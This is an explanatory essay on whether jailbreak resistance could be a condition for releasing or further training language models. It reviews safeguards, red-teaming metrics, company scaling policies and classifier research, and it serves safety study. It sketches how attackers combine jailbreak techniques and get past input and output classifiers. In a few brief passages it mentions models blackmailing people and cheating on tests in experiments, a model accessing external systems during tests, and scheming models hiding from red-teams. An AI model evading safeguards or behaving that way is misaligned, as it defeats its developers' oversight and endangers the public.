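# Jailbreak resistance as a condition for releasing a language model: whether it can be achieved, and what a test of it would require

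## What is a jailbreak, and what would it mean for a model to resist one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. The companies that build these models try to stop them from helping with certain tasks, such as making biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the company's safeguards and obtains the help they block. The attacker uses only the prompt, without stealing anything or altering the model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, had spent two years working on the problem with most of the leading developers and had jailbroken every model it tried.

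Given that record, it is fair to ask whether jailbreak resistance could ever be a condition for releasing a model. The question applies only to models that people use through the developer's own servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals directly.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, from which it gradually learns patterns. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting "base model" contains a broad range of information, some of it dangerous. In the report's example, a model trained on virology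 papers may be better at helping with harmful biology.

Post-training then changes what the model does with this information. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests and rewards the model for declining them. Developers also write jailbreaks themselves and train the model to decline those, which is called adversarial training. Both methods depend on examples, so a developer has to know of an attack, or something close to it, before training against it, and attackers keep producing new ones. Post-training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove its knowledge of virology, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway.

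Some developers filter dangerous material out of pretraining data, and Bengio and colleagues consider this effective against some capabilities. But the datasets are enormous, the filters make mistakes, and filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also removes useful knowledge, since much of the biology that would help an attacker helps vaccine researchers too.

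### The layers around the model

A model such as GPT-5 is only one part of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and other parts. Much of a developer's protection is in those other parts. Below, "safeguards" means all of the protection, whether in the model or outside it: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access rules.

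*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. A user must prove their identity to open an account. When the user sends a request, an input classifier (a separate AI system that judges whether text is harmful) examines it and may block it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse. If the model answers, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together and can withhold the answer. The system logs every block. A user who keeps triggering blocks faces a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it updates the model and the classifiers using any jailbreaks that have been found.

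Real systems look similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway, along with automated checks for suspicious patterns across conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* includes "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective as attacks change. Access rules can also split one model into two products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with strong safeguards. On the same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

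Anyone who reports that a model withstood an attack therefore has to specify whether the attackers faced the bare model or the whole system. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the bare model and 4.4% of the time when input and output classifiers were added. OpenAI deliberately leaves the full production safeguards off in its jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6, which it describes as a measure of one layer. A reader who took those scores as a measure of the whole product's security would underrate that security.

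A test of the whole system can mislead in the opposite direction, because a good overall result may depend on a single safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares seven individual safeguards under the same class of attack. With no defence, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model, which is a separate model that screens for harmful content, reduced that to 3% on its own. Five of the other six safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error of the undefended rate. A system using all seven would presumably have scored well, but almost entirely because of the guard model, and an attacker who got past it would have met little resistance from the rest.

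### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. Anthropic sorts them into minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. These categories depend on what the company calls a "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

In a hypothetical school, pupils have a homework assistant that must never supply answers to the final exams. As a safety margin, the developer also blocks any question that mentions the exams. One pupil rewords a question and learns which chapters the maths exam covers. This is a minor jailbreak, because it breaches only the safety margin and reveals something the developer hardly minds giving. Another pupil finds a narrow jailbreak, a phrasing that makes the assistant solve the exam's fractions problems but fails on geometry and on every other subject.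 A third finds a universal jailbreak, which gets answers to any exam question in any subject and so makes the exams useless.

A jailbreak's breadth matters for serious misuse because the attacker needs many answers. In its 2025 report on safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic expected that people trying to build such weapons would need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. With a narrow jailbreak, they would have to find another one for each new kind of question.

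Researchers disagree about what makes a jailbreak "universal". Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into a prompt whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give. In a bounty programme for its classifiers, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. A technique that obtained eight answers out of ten could meet FAR.AI's threshold but fail Anthropic's, so anyone who claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak needs to define the term.

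### Counting successes and refusals

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. A red team may consist of employees, contractors or members of the public who attack for a reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might try much harder than the red team.

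The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack obtains the blocked help. Counting attempts and counting requests can give very different rates. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts at each of ten harmful requests, and exactly one attempt per request succeeds. The success rate is 1% by attempts but 100% by requests, since the team got every answer it wanted.

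The attack success rate also differs from the share of prompts that get past a filter, because a prompt that gets through still has to produce something harmful. Another AI model often judges whether the answers are harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

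A test of jailbreak resistance also needs to measure over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. The figures below are invented for a hypothetical test with 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests.

| System | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Very cautious | 2 of 100 | 150 of 1,000 |
| Less cautious | 5 of 100 | 4 of 1,000 |

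Ranking the three systems by attack success alone would put the unusable one first. Of the other two, on a service with a million harmless requests a day, the very cautious system turns away 150,000 and the less cautious one 4,000. Whether turning away fewer harmless requests is worth letting through three more attacks in every hundred depends on what those attacks would unlock.

Developers face this choice in practice. Anthropic says its first prototype classifiers resisted attack well but refused too many harmless queries. The later version, which had the 4.4% attack success rate, raised refusals by only 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too small a change to distinguish from chance, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, accepting that it would block many more harmless requests. OpenAI wrote that the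 cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the blocked activity was harmless. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Sol's successor handles unsafe requests more safely and also makes fewer unnecessary refusals, which is a more useful claim because it covers both kinds of error.

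### Three meanings of "robust"

When people call a model robust against jailbreaks, they may mean that no jailbreak exists, that nobody found one with a stated amount of effort, or that finding one takes an attacker more effort than it is worth. A test that could support one of these claims may be useless for another.

The strongest claim is that no jailbreak exists for a model. Testing can't prove this, because nobody can try every prompt, though a single working prompt would disprove it. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known building blocks for jailbreaks and calculated that these alone combine into more than 100 million variants, of which they tested 1,500. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model this robust.

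A test can support the claim that nobody found a jailbreak with a stated amount of effort. A natural unit of effort is the attacker-hour, one hour of work by one person trying to break the safeguards. In Anthropic's bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, with up to $15,000 on offer, and none found a universal jailbreak. Measuring effort also allows comparisons between systems that do break. Davies described two models released six months apart. The team took about ten minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second.

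But hours are a rough measure, as Davies said, and they depend on what the attacker wants and who the attacker is. The team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The attacker's skill matters at least as much. When Timm and colleagues combined their building blocks at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of 500 when experts chose the combinations. A report of "no jailbreak found" is therefore of almost no use unless it includes who looked, for what and for how long.

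The third meaning concerns how much effort a jailbreak takes. Clymer and colleagues compare the time an attacker would spend evading the safeguards with the time the model's help would save. Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 200 hours without AI and 120 hours with an unguarded model. If finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours, the novice does better without the model. If it takes ten, the model still saves 70 hours instead of 80, so the safeguards will deter hardly anyone. On this view, a model can have known weaknesses and still be robust enough. Anthropic described a similar aim for Fable 5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce and to use monitoring to catch those that succeed.

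In July 2026, FAR.AI used an automated random search to measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The search found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could give only a minimum cost for those two. These figures are the cost of finding a jailbreak in the first place. Once someone posts it online, the next user pays almost nothing until the developer fixes it, so patching and monitoring matter a great deal.

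A jailbreak is also worth more to some attackers than to others. Clymer and colleagues have in mind a lone novice with less than $30,000. A hundred full-time staff would get through Anthropic's 3,000 hours in under a week, and a hostile government might consider that a small effort. No one can yet use the hours a jailbreak takes to estimate danger with much confidence. Google DeepMind researchers write that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

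### Release gates and training gates

A release gate is a test that a model must pass before the public may use it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer does not deploy the assistant if the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Anthropic has imposed a requirement of this kind on itself. For models that might substantially help with weapons of mass destruction, its standard requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interprets this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, which make attacks harder but need not prevent every jailbreak.

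A training gate is a test that a current model must pass before its developer may train a stronger one. Some company policies come close to this. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Meta will not release a model at a "high" level of risk and stops development at a "critical" level. OpenAI commits to halting development at its own critical level until its safeguards meet a set standard. In both cases, the trigger is how dangerous the model is, not whether an existing model has survived attack. OpenAI has paused a large training run, which it restarted on August 28, 2026 with new safety and security requirements in place.

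A release gate and a training gate guard against different dangers. A release gate protects against outsiders who misuse the model. Any layer of safeguards can stop them, so a developer whose model fails can add classifiers or restrict the model to a vetted group, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A training gate guards against dangers from a successor that does not exist yet, and a jailbreak test of the current model is only indirect evidence about that successor. Passing shows that the developer can build good safeguards, but not that it will put the same work into the next model. That work matters because Davies found that targeted investment, far more than the models' growing ability, accounts for the progress so far. If classifiers stopped most of the attacks, passing also shows little about how the model itself behaves.

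Failing a release gate delays a product while research continues, whereas failing a training gate stops the research, possibly including work that would have led to better safeguards. However, a company bound only by a release gate could keep a failed model in-house and use it to help build the next one. OpenAI introduced an evaluation that can block a model from internal use for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. That evaluation tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends, and not its resistance to jailbreaks.

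## Who has proposed that a model must survive attack before release or further training?

The strictest jailbreak-resistance requirement would have a developer release a model, let the public attack it for a fixed period, and train a stronger one only if nobody broke it. Nobody seems to have published this exact proposal, though most of its parts exist separately. One writer wanted the public to attack models openly but did not make release or training depend on the result. Others proposed conditions for further training that don't involve resistance to attack. AI companies have promised to hold back a release if expert attackers succeed.

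The fixed period also has a precedent in *Safety standards*, a forum post on regulating AI developers. The post gives an example of a rule for systems that can replicate without human help. Before deploying such a system, the developer would have to spend at least 5% of its training cost on security audits over one month. But a gate has to be something a model can fail, and a developer meets this rule by paying for the audits, whatever the auditors find.

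### Inviting the public to attack

Vojta Kovarik came closest to proposing the public half of the idea in *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, a forum post that he introduced as unpolished thoughts. He argued that people who jailbreak released models are already doing a kind of red-teaming, but that they often break the terms of use to do it, and that nobody has a good overview of the results. He wanted companies to permit these attacks, perhaps with light registration, and to state publicly what their models will never produce. He doubted that any company understood its models well enough to promise this, and expected at best a list of outputs that the company was "trying really hard" to prevent.

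To show that a company doesn't control its model, a tester has to obtain an output that the company clearly tried to prevent, and many of those are illegal, harmful or risky for an academic to publish. Kovarik proposed that the company also prohibit a harmless output for testers to target. It might announce, for example, that nobody can get its model to draw the chief executive kissing an elephant, or to write stories about Victorian England. This prohibition should be about as hard to enforce as good behaviour in general, and the company should put as much effort into it as into its real prohibitions. Kovarik expected companies to cheat by adding a filter for the specific output, so he wanted broad targets or several of them.

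An independent body could publish the results, with harmful content removed, while attackers kept their techniques secret. Kovarik wanted this secrecy because a company that sees each successful prompt can train the model against it and wait for the next one. The company has far more resources than the attackers, so it will win that contest without having found a better method. He wanted to test whether the existing methods work, not to give the company more training examples.

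One commenter thought the plan assumed that companies equate an unbreakable model with a safe one and would slow down if someone proved them wrong. Kovarik agreed that both assumptions are probably false. He thought companies slow down only under outside pressure, and that a visible record of jailbreaks would add some by casting doubt on their assurances.

Commenters also objected that substitute targets would make companies guard against pretend dangers, when good computer security starts from the threats that matter. Kovarik replied that a company that can guarantee its model never says one thing is better placed to guarantee that it never says another, and somewhat better placed to control AI in general. Someone else suggested asking for instructions for drugs or bombs, since anybody can find better ones online. Kovarik sometimes did this, but he pointed out that it gives the company an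 excuse. He also wondered whether the outputs that embarrass a company tend to be the harmful ones.

The substitute target is the most useful idea in Kovarik's post for anyone designing a gate, because a public trial that used real weapons instructions would reveal some of them each time an attacker succeeded. Keeping the attack secret would cause problems, since a regulator who delayed a training run would need proof that the attack was genuine, and the company would want to know what to fix. Kovarik suggested that trusted people could vouch for a result, which might satisfy the regulator but wouldn't tell the company what to fix. He proposed no time period, pass mark or penalty beyond publicity.

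### Training gates that test something else

*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a 2023 forum post, proposed that developers must pass a prediction test before proceeding. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For the test, a government would supply hundreds of new prompts, and the developer would have to predict those probabilities without running the model.

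Suppose the developer predicted that the model would give the word "unlocked" a 20% chance of coming next after a given prompt, and the model gives it 40%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 0.69. An examiner would average such errors over all the prompts and compare the average with a fixed limit. The developer could not use another AI to make the predictions unless the developer could predict that AI equally well. The developer might also have to pass this test at regular checkpoints before continuing training.

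A developer who passed the test would probably understand the model in great detail, which makes the test attractive but also means nobody could pass it soon. The post's author thought that even for a tiny model with 6.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), passing would probably be impossible without serious effort.

In the comments, critics pointed out a more fundamental flaw in the test. A very capable model with hidden aims could imitate web text almost perfectly, so the developer could predict its behavior simply by predicting web text, until the model saw a good chance to act differently. Another critic noted that a developer could train a model to be stupid unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for emissions tests. The author stopped presenting the test as sufficient for release. In March 2024 the author withdrew support for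 the whole proposal for a different reason, having stopped believing in "deceptive alignment", the idea that a model might behave well in training to conceal other aims.

One commenter on the post wanted an attack test instead, arguing that officials would be unlikely to restrain a major industry over token probabilities unless someone could link them to citizens' safety. The commenter thought a better standard would be that the model will not do a particular dangerous thing even when an independent team with unrestricted access tries to make it happen. The post's author replied that developers should do that too. This may be the closest anyone has come to proposing that a model must survive attack before further training, but the proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify how many hours the test should last or what counts as a successful attack.

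Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out a much more detailed procedure for making further training depend on a test. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, pause work on similar models, restrict access to any already in use and withhold related research. Other developers would learn of the result and pause similar work. Developers would resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law.

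In this scheme, a model fails if it can do something dangerous, whether or not it would refuse. Alaga and Schuett allow that other kinds of test could trigger a pause, but a jailbreak would be a poor trigger. They want pauses to be rare because pauses are so disruptive, and the UK government team that Davies described had jailbroken every model it tried. Pausing the whole industry after each jailbreak would have left it hardly able to operate. A jailbreak test would fit better at the end of the process, as one of the precautions a developer must demonstrate before resuming.

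### What the companies promised

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from September 2023, made attackers' failure an explicit condition of releasing any model that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse (Anthropic, 2023). World-class experts and prompt engineers had to attack the model and "fail to elicit" information that would significantly enable a catastrophe. They would attack the whole system, including its refusal training and misuse detection. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic.

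The 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, contrasts this pledge with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The difference is the same as with the month of audits, since a company can keep a promise to red-team no matter what the attackers find. But a trial of many dozens of hours now looks modest beside the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's later bounty programme.

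The 2023 policy also set a condition for further training, but the condition did not involve jailbreaks. Anthropic committed to pause training before a model became too capable for the "containment measures" in place, which mainly protect the weights from theft. It would test for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold. A model's refusals did not count in its favour, because anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

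By May 2025 the condition for release was looser. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for red-teaming to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help far beyond what other tools offer. This allowed the experts occasional successes, where the first version had required them to fail. A footnote leaves open the number of hours, the attackers' level of access and the pass mark, because a sensible threshold depends on how well the company monitors use and how quickly it responds to jailbreaks. That is reasonable, since a jailbreak that lasts a day does less harm than one that lasts a month, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which result would have stopped a release.

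Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

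Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends industry-wide that any developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons present a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For more dangerous models, the case should also cover well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It expects to meet the first recommendation but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

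Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up in this rewrite. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, emphasises that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than an obligation to pause after a stated result.

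The other large developers never set such a specific condition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying very capable models until the company has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are enough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Red-teaming is one way to test the safeguards, but the framework doesn't specify a result that would block release.

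OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework and a pause in training in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI therefore stopped training for safety reasons, but it did so after its own model's behavior in a test, not after a jailbreak by the public.

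Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision. These scores predate the 2026 revisions and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

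### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like a public trial, the wait would have a fixed length, but it would end whether or not anyone had broken the model. Amodei also called for outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A regulator with that power could presumably consider jailbreaks.

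Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

Neither proposal is a jailbreak test. The US government came closer in June 2026, when it shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged narrow jailbreak, but the shutdown came days after the launch and applied to a single model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions the episode.

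### Do jailbreaks show that developers lack control?

The argument for letting jailbreaks delay training, and not only release, is that they show a company's methods don't reliably control what its model does, since strangers can obtain output the company tried hard to prevent. The company will use much the same methods on a stronger and more dangerous model, so it should not build that model yet.

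Kovarik reasons similarly, although he relies on public pressure to slow the companies down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, also treats jailbreaks as evidence of poor control. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* (2026) lists them alongside cases of models blackmailing people in experiments and cheating on tests. MIRI says that a few words are enough to jailbreak any AI to date, and that people often find those words within hours of a model's release.

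The record supports a weaker claim. The UK team did break every model, but the bounty programme showed that a few words are no longer enough to break the best-defended systems. The team also broke the same model far faster on some subjects than on others. If a company put little work into preventing an output, obtaining that output reveals little about what the company could prevent if it tried. The argument depends on cases where the company made a real effort, which is why Kovarik's demand that companies name their prohibited outputs in advance has a use beyond publicity.

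Resisting hostile users and having acceptable aims are different properties. A test that used forged letters might fail an honest bank clerk and pass an embezzler who is good at spotting forgeries. Similarly, a model with no harmful aims can give in to a clever prompt, and a model with harmful aims might refuse every harmful request from a stranger.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, raises a related problem with using red-teaming to judge a model's aims. A scheming model, meaning one that secretly works against its developer, could take catastrophic actions so rarely that it took none during testing. Its behaviour under attack would then not be strong evidence that it was safe.

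Anthropic asks a developer to show that its safeguards against misuse are hard to jailbreak. For the separate danger of misaligned AI, it asks the developer to show that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. That evidence could include limits on what the systems can access, monitoring inside the company, and signs that the systems have no tendency to deceive.

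The argument from control has some merit, because developers use similar training to teach a model to refuse and to teach it to be honest. If a model's refusals fail under an unusual prompt even though the company worked hard on them, its other trained behaviour might also fail in unusual situations, which is roughly Kovarik's point about guarantees. But surviving an attack is much weaker evidence that the other behaviour will hold, because the model may have survived only thanks to a separate classifier.

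A narrower argument for a training gate avoids this difficulty. Developers use their current models to help build the next ones, so those models could influence how their successors are trained and tested. An employee who jailbroke such a model could turn it against the project, even if the model had no harmful aims. Anthropic recommends that companies whose AI can automate most of their research protect against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and warns that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than public products. Jailbreak resistance in the internal model would directly protect the successor's training. However, the red team would have to attack the system that employees use, which a public trial of the released product would not test.

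## How do developers harden a model, and how far has it got them?

Whether a jailbreak test is a reasonable demand depends on what developers can do to pass it. They can train the model to refuse, screen its inputs and outputs, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. Each method has a drawback, usually that it takes more computing power or frustrates users who ask harmless questions. The strongest systems combine several methods.

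### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training adds little to the cost of running a model because it adds no extra step to each answer, but on its own it can be very weak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined the refusals built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. A jailbreak published for the previous version worked unchanged.

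The usual way to strengthen refusals is adversarial training, in which the developer also trains the model on jailbreaks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a paper from OpenAI, give the standard formula. Let *x* be a request, *y* the correct response and *T* a set of disguises that an attacker might put on the request. The developer looks for the model *f* that minimises the average, over all the training requests, of

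max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)

where *L* measures how far the model's response is from the correct one. In other words, the developer finds the disguise that works best on each request and adjusts the model until even that one gets a refusal. This takes a lot of computing power, since every adjustment can change which disguise works best.

The set *T* is a bigger problem than the cost, because nobody can list every disguise in advance. Zaremba and colleagues compare the contest with attackers to whack-a-mole. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave argued that covering the possibilities gets exponentially harder as models accept longer prompts. OpenAI has automated part of the search by having one model attack another. This should find new disguises faster, but it can't show that none are left.

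OpenAI also trains its models to give the safe part of an answer rather than always refusing outright, so a question about making explosives might produce a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and some safety advice. This gives the user something useful but makes testing harder, because many academic tests counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer began by agreeing to help. Gleave now considers that method badly broken.

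### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In an approach OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, developers train the model to use this reasoning to check requests against their safety rules.

In January 2025 Zaremba and colleagues published tests of how far longer reasoning alone protects OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker who controlled part of the prompt tried to make it answer 42. The researchers gave the models more computing power for reasoning, without training them against any of the attacks, and in many tests the attacker's success rate fell towards zero. Longer reasoning also makes a model better at ordinary work, which many defences make worse, but each answer takes longer and costs more.

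Tests with real misuse requests gave mixed results. Attackers sometimes found a wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more reasoning did not reduce their success in those cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. Vague rules are hard to avoid in biology and computing, where much of the dangerous knowledge also has ordinary uses.

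Timm and colleagues, who tested much newer models in July 2026, also found that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. They ran most of their tests at or near each model's highest reasoning setting, so a customer who chooses a faster, cheaper setting may get a model that is less resistant than the tests suggest.

### Do larger models resist better?

Before 2025, little evidence suggested that scaling up models would make them resistant to jailbreaks. In a 2024 talk, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that his field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The same year, Ren and colleagues found that models pretrained with more computing power did worse on jailbreak tests.

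Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and an attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time on the largest, which has about 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, though, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size.

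Size helped more when combined with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to reach a given level of resistance, and they were often better at resisting attacks unlike those in training. But each example took more computing power to process, so smaller models gained more resistance for the same amount of computing power.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time as the defender used more for adversarial training. For every model size they tested, doubling the defender's computing power less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If the attacker's amount rose by 40% with each doubling, for example, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computing power as at the start and the attacker only about 29 times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models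 grew, and the researchers think that large enough models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend.

These results probably overstate the attacker's advantage over a commercial product. One of the main attacks relied on the model's internal numbers, which a hosted service keeps private, and on most tasks the attacker only had to change a one-word verdict. The attacker also didn't have to get past a filter or risk losing an account.

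### Classifiers trained from written rules

The clearest measured improvements have come from systems outside the model, and Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds them. Its Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow. In Anthropic's example, the rules permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.

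Claude then writes many prompts and answers for every category on the list, both permitted and forbidden. Anthropic translates these into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training material contains the same content in many forms. This is called synthetic data because a model wrote it, not real users. Each example already has a label, since Claude wrote it for a known category. Anthropic trains the classifiers on this data and on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, which help limit over-refusal.

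The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop the answer partway. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can add to the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

In Anthropic's test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, these classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. Some of the prompts were designed to target classifiers, but Anthropic generated all of them in advance. A person whose prompt fails can change it and try again, so the 4.4% is a better measure of what classifiers add than of a determined attacker's chances. Someone found a universal jailbreak in a public demonstration in February 2025.

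### A cheaper second generation

Anthropic published an improved system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. In the first version, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. In tests with human attackers, this more than halved the rate of serious breaks, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

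To reduce the cost of screening, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one screens all traffic and passes on the roughly 10% that looks suspicious. A false alarm at this stage does little harm because it leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model produces each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results, with a constant *b*:

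score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

A high score means the activations resemble those that accompany harmful exchanges. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic calculates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

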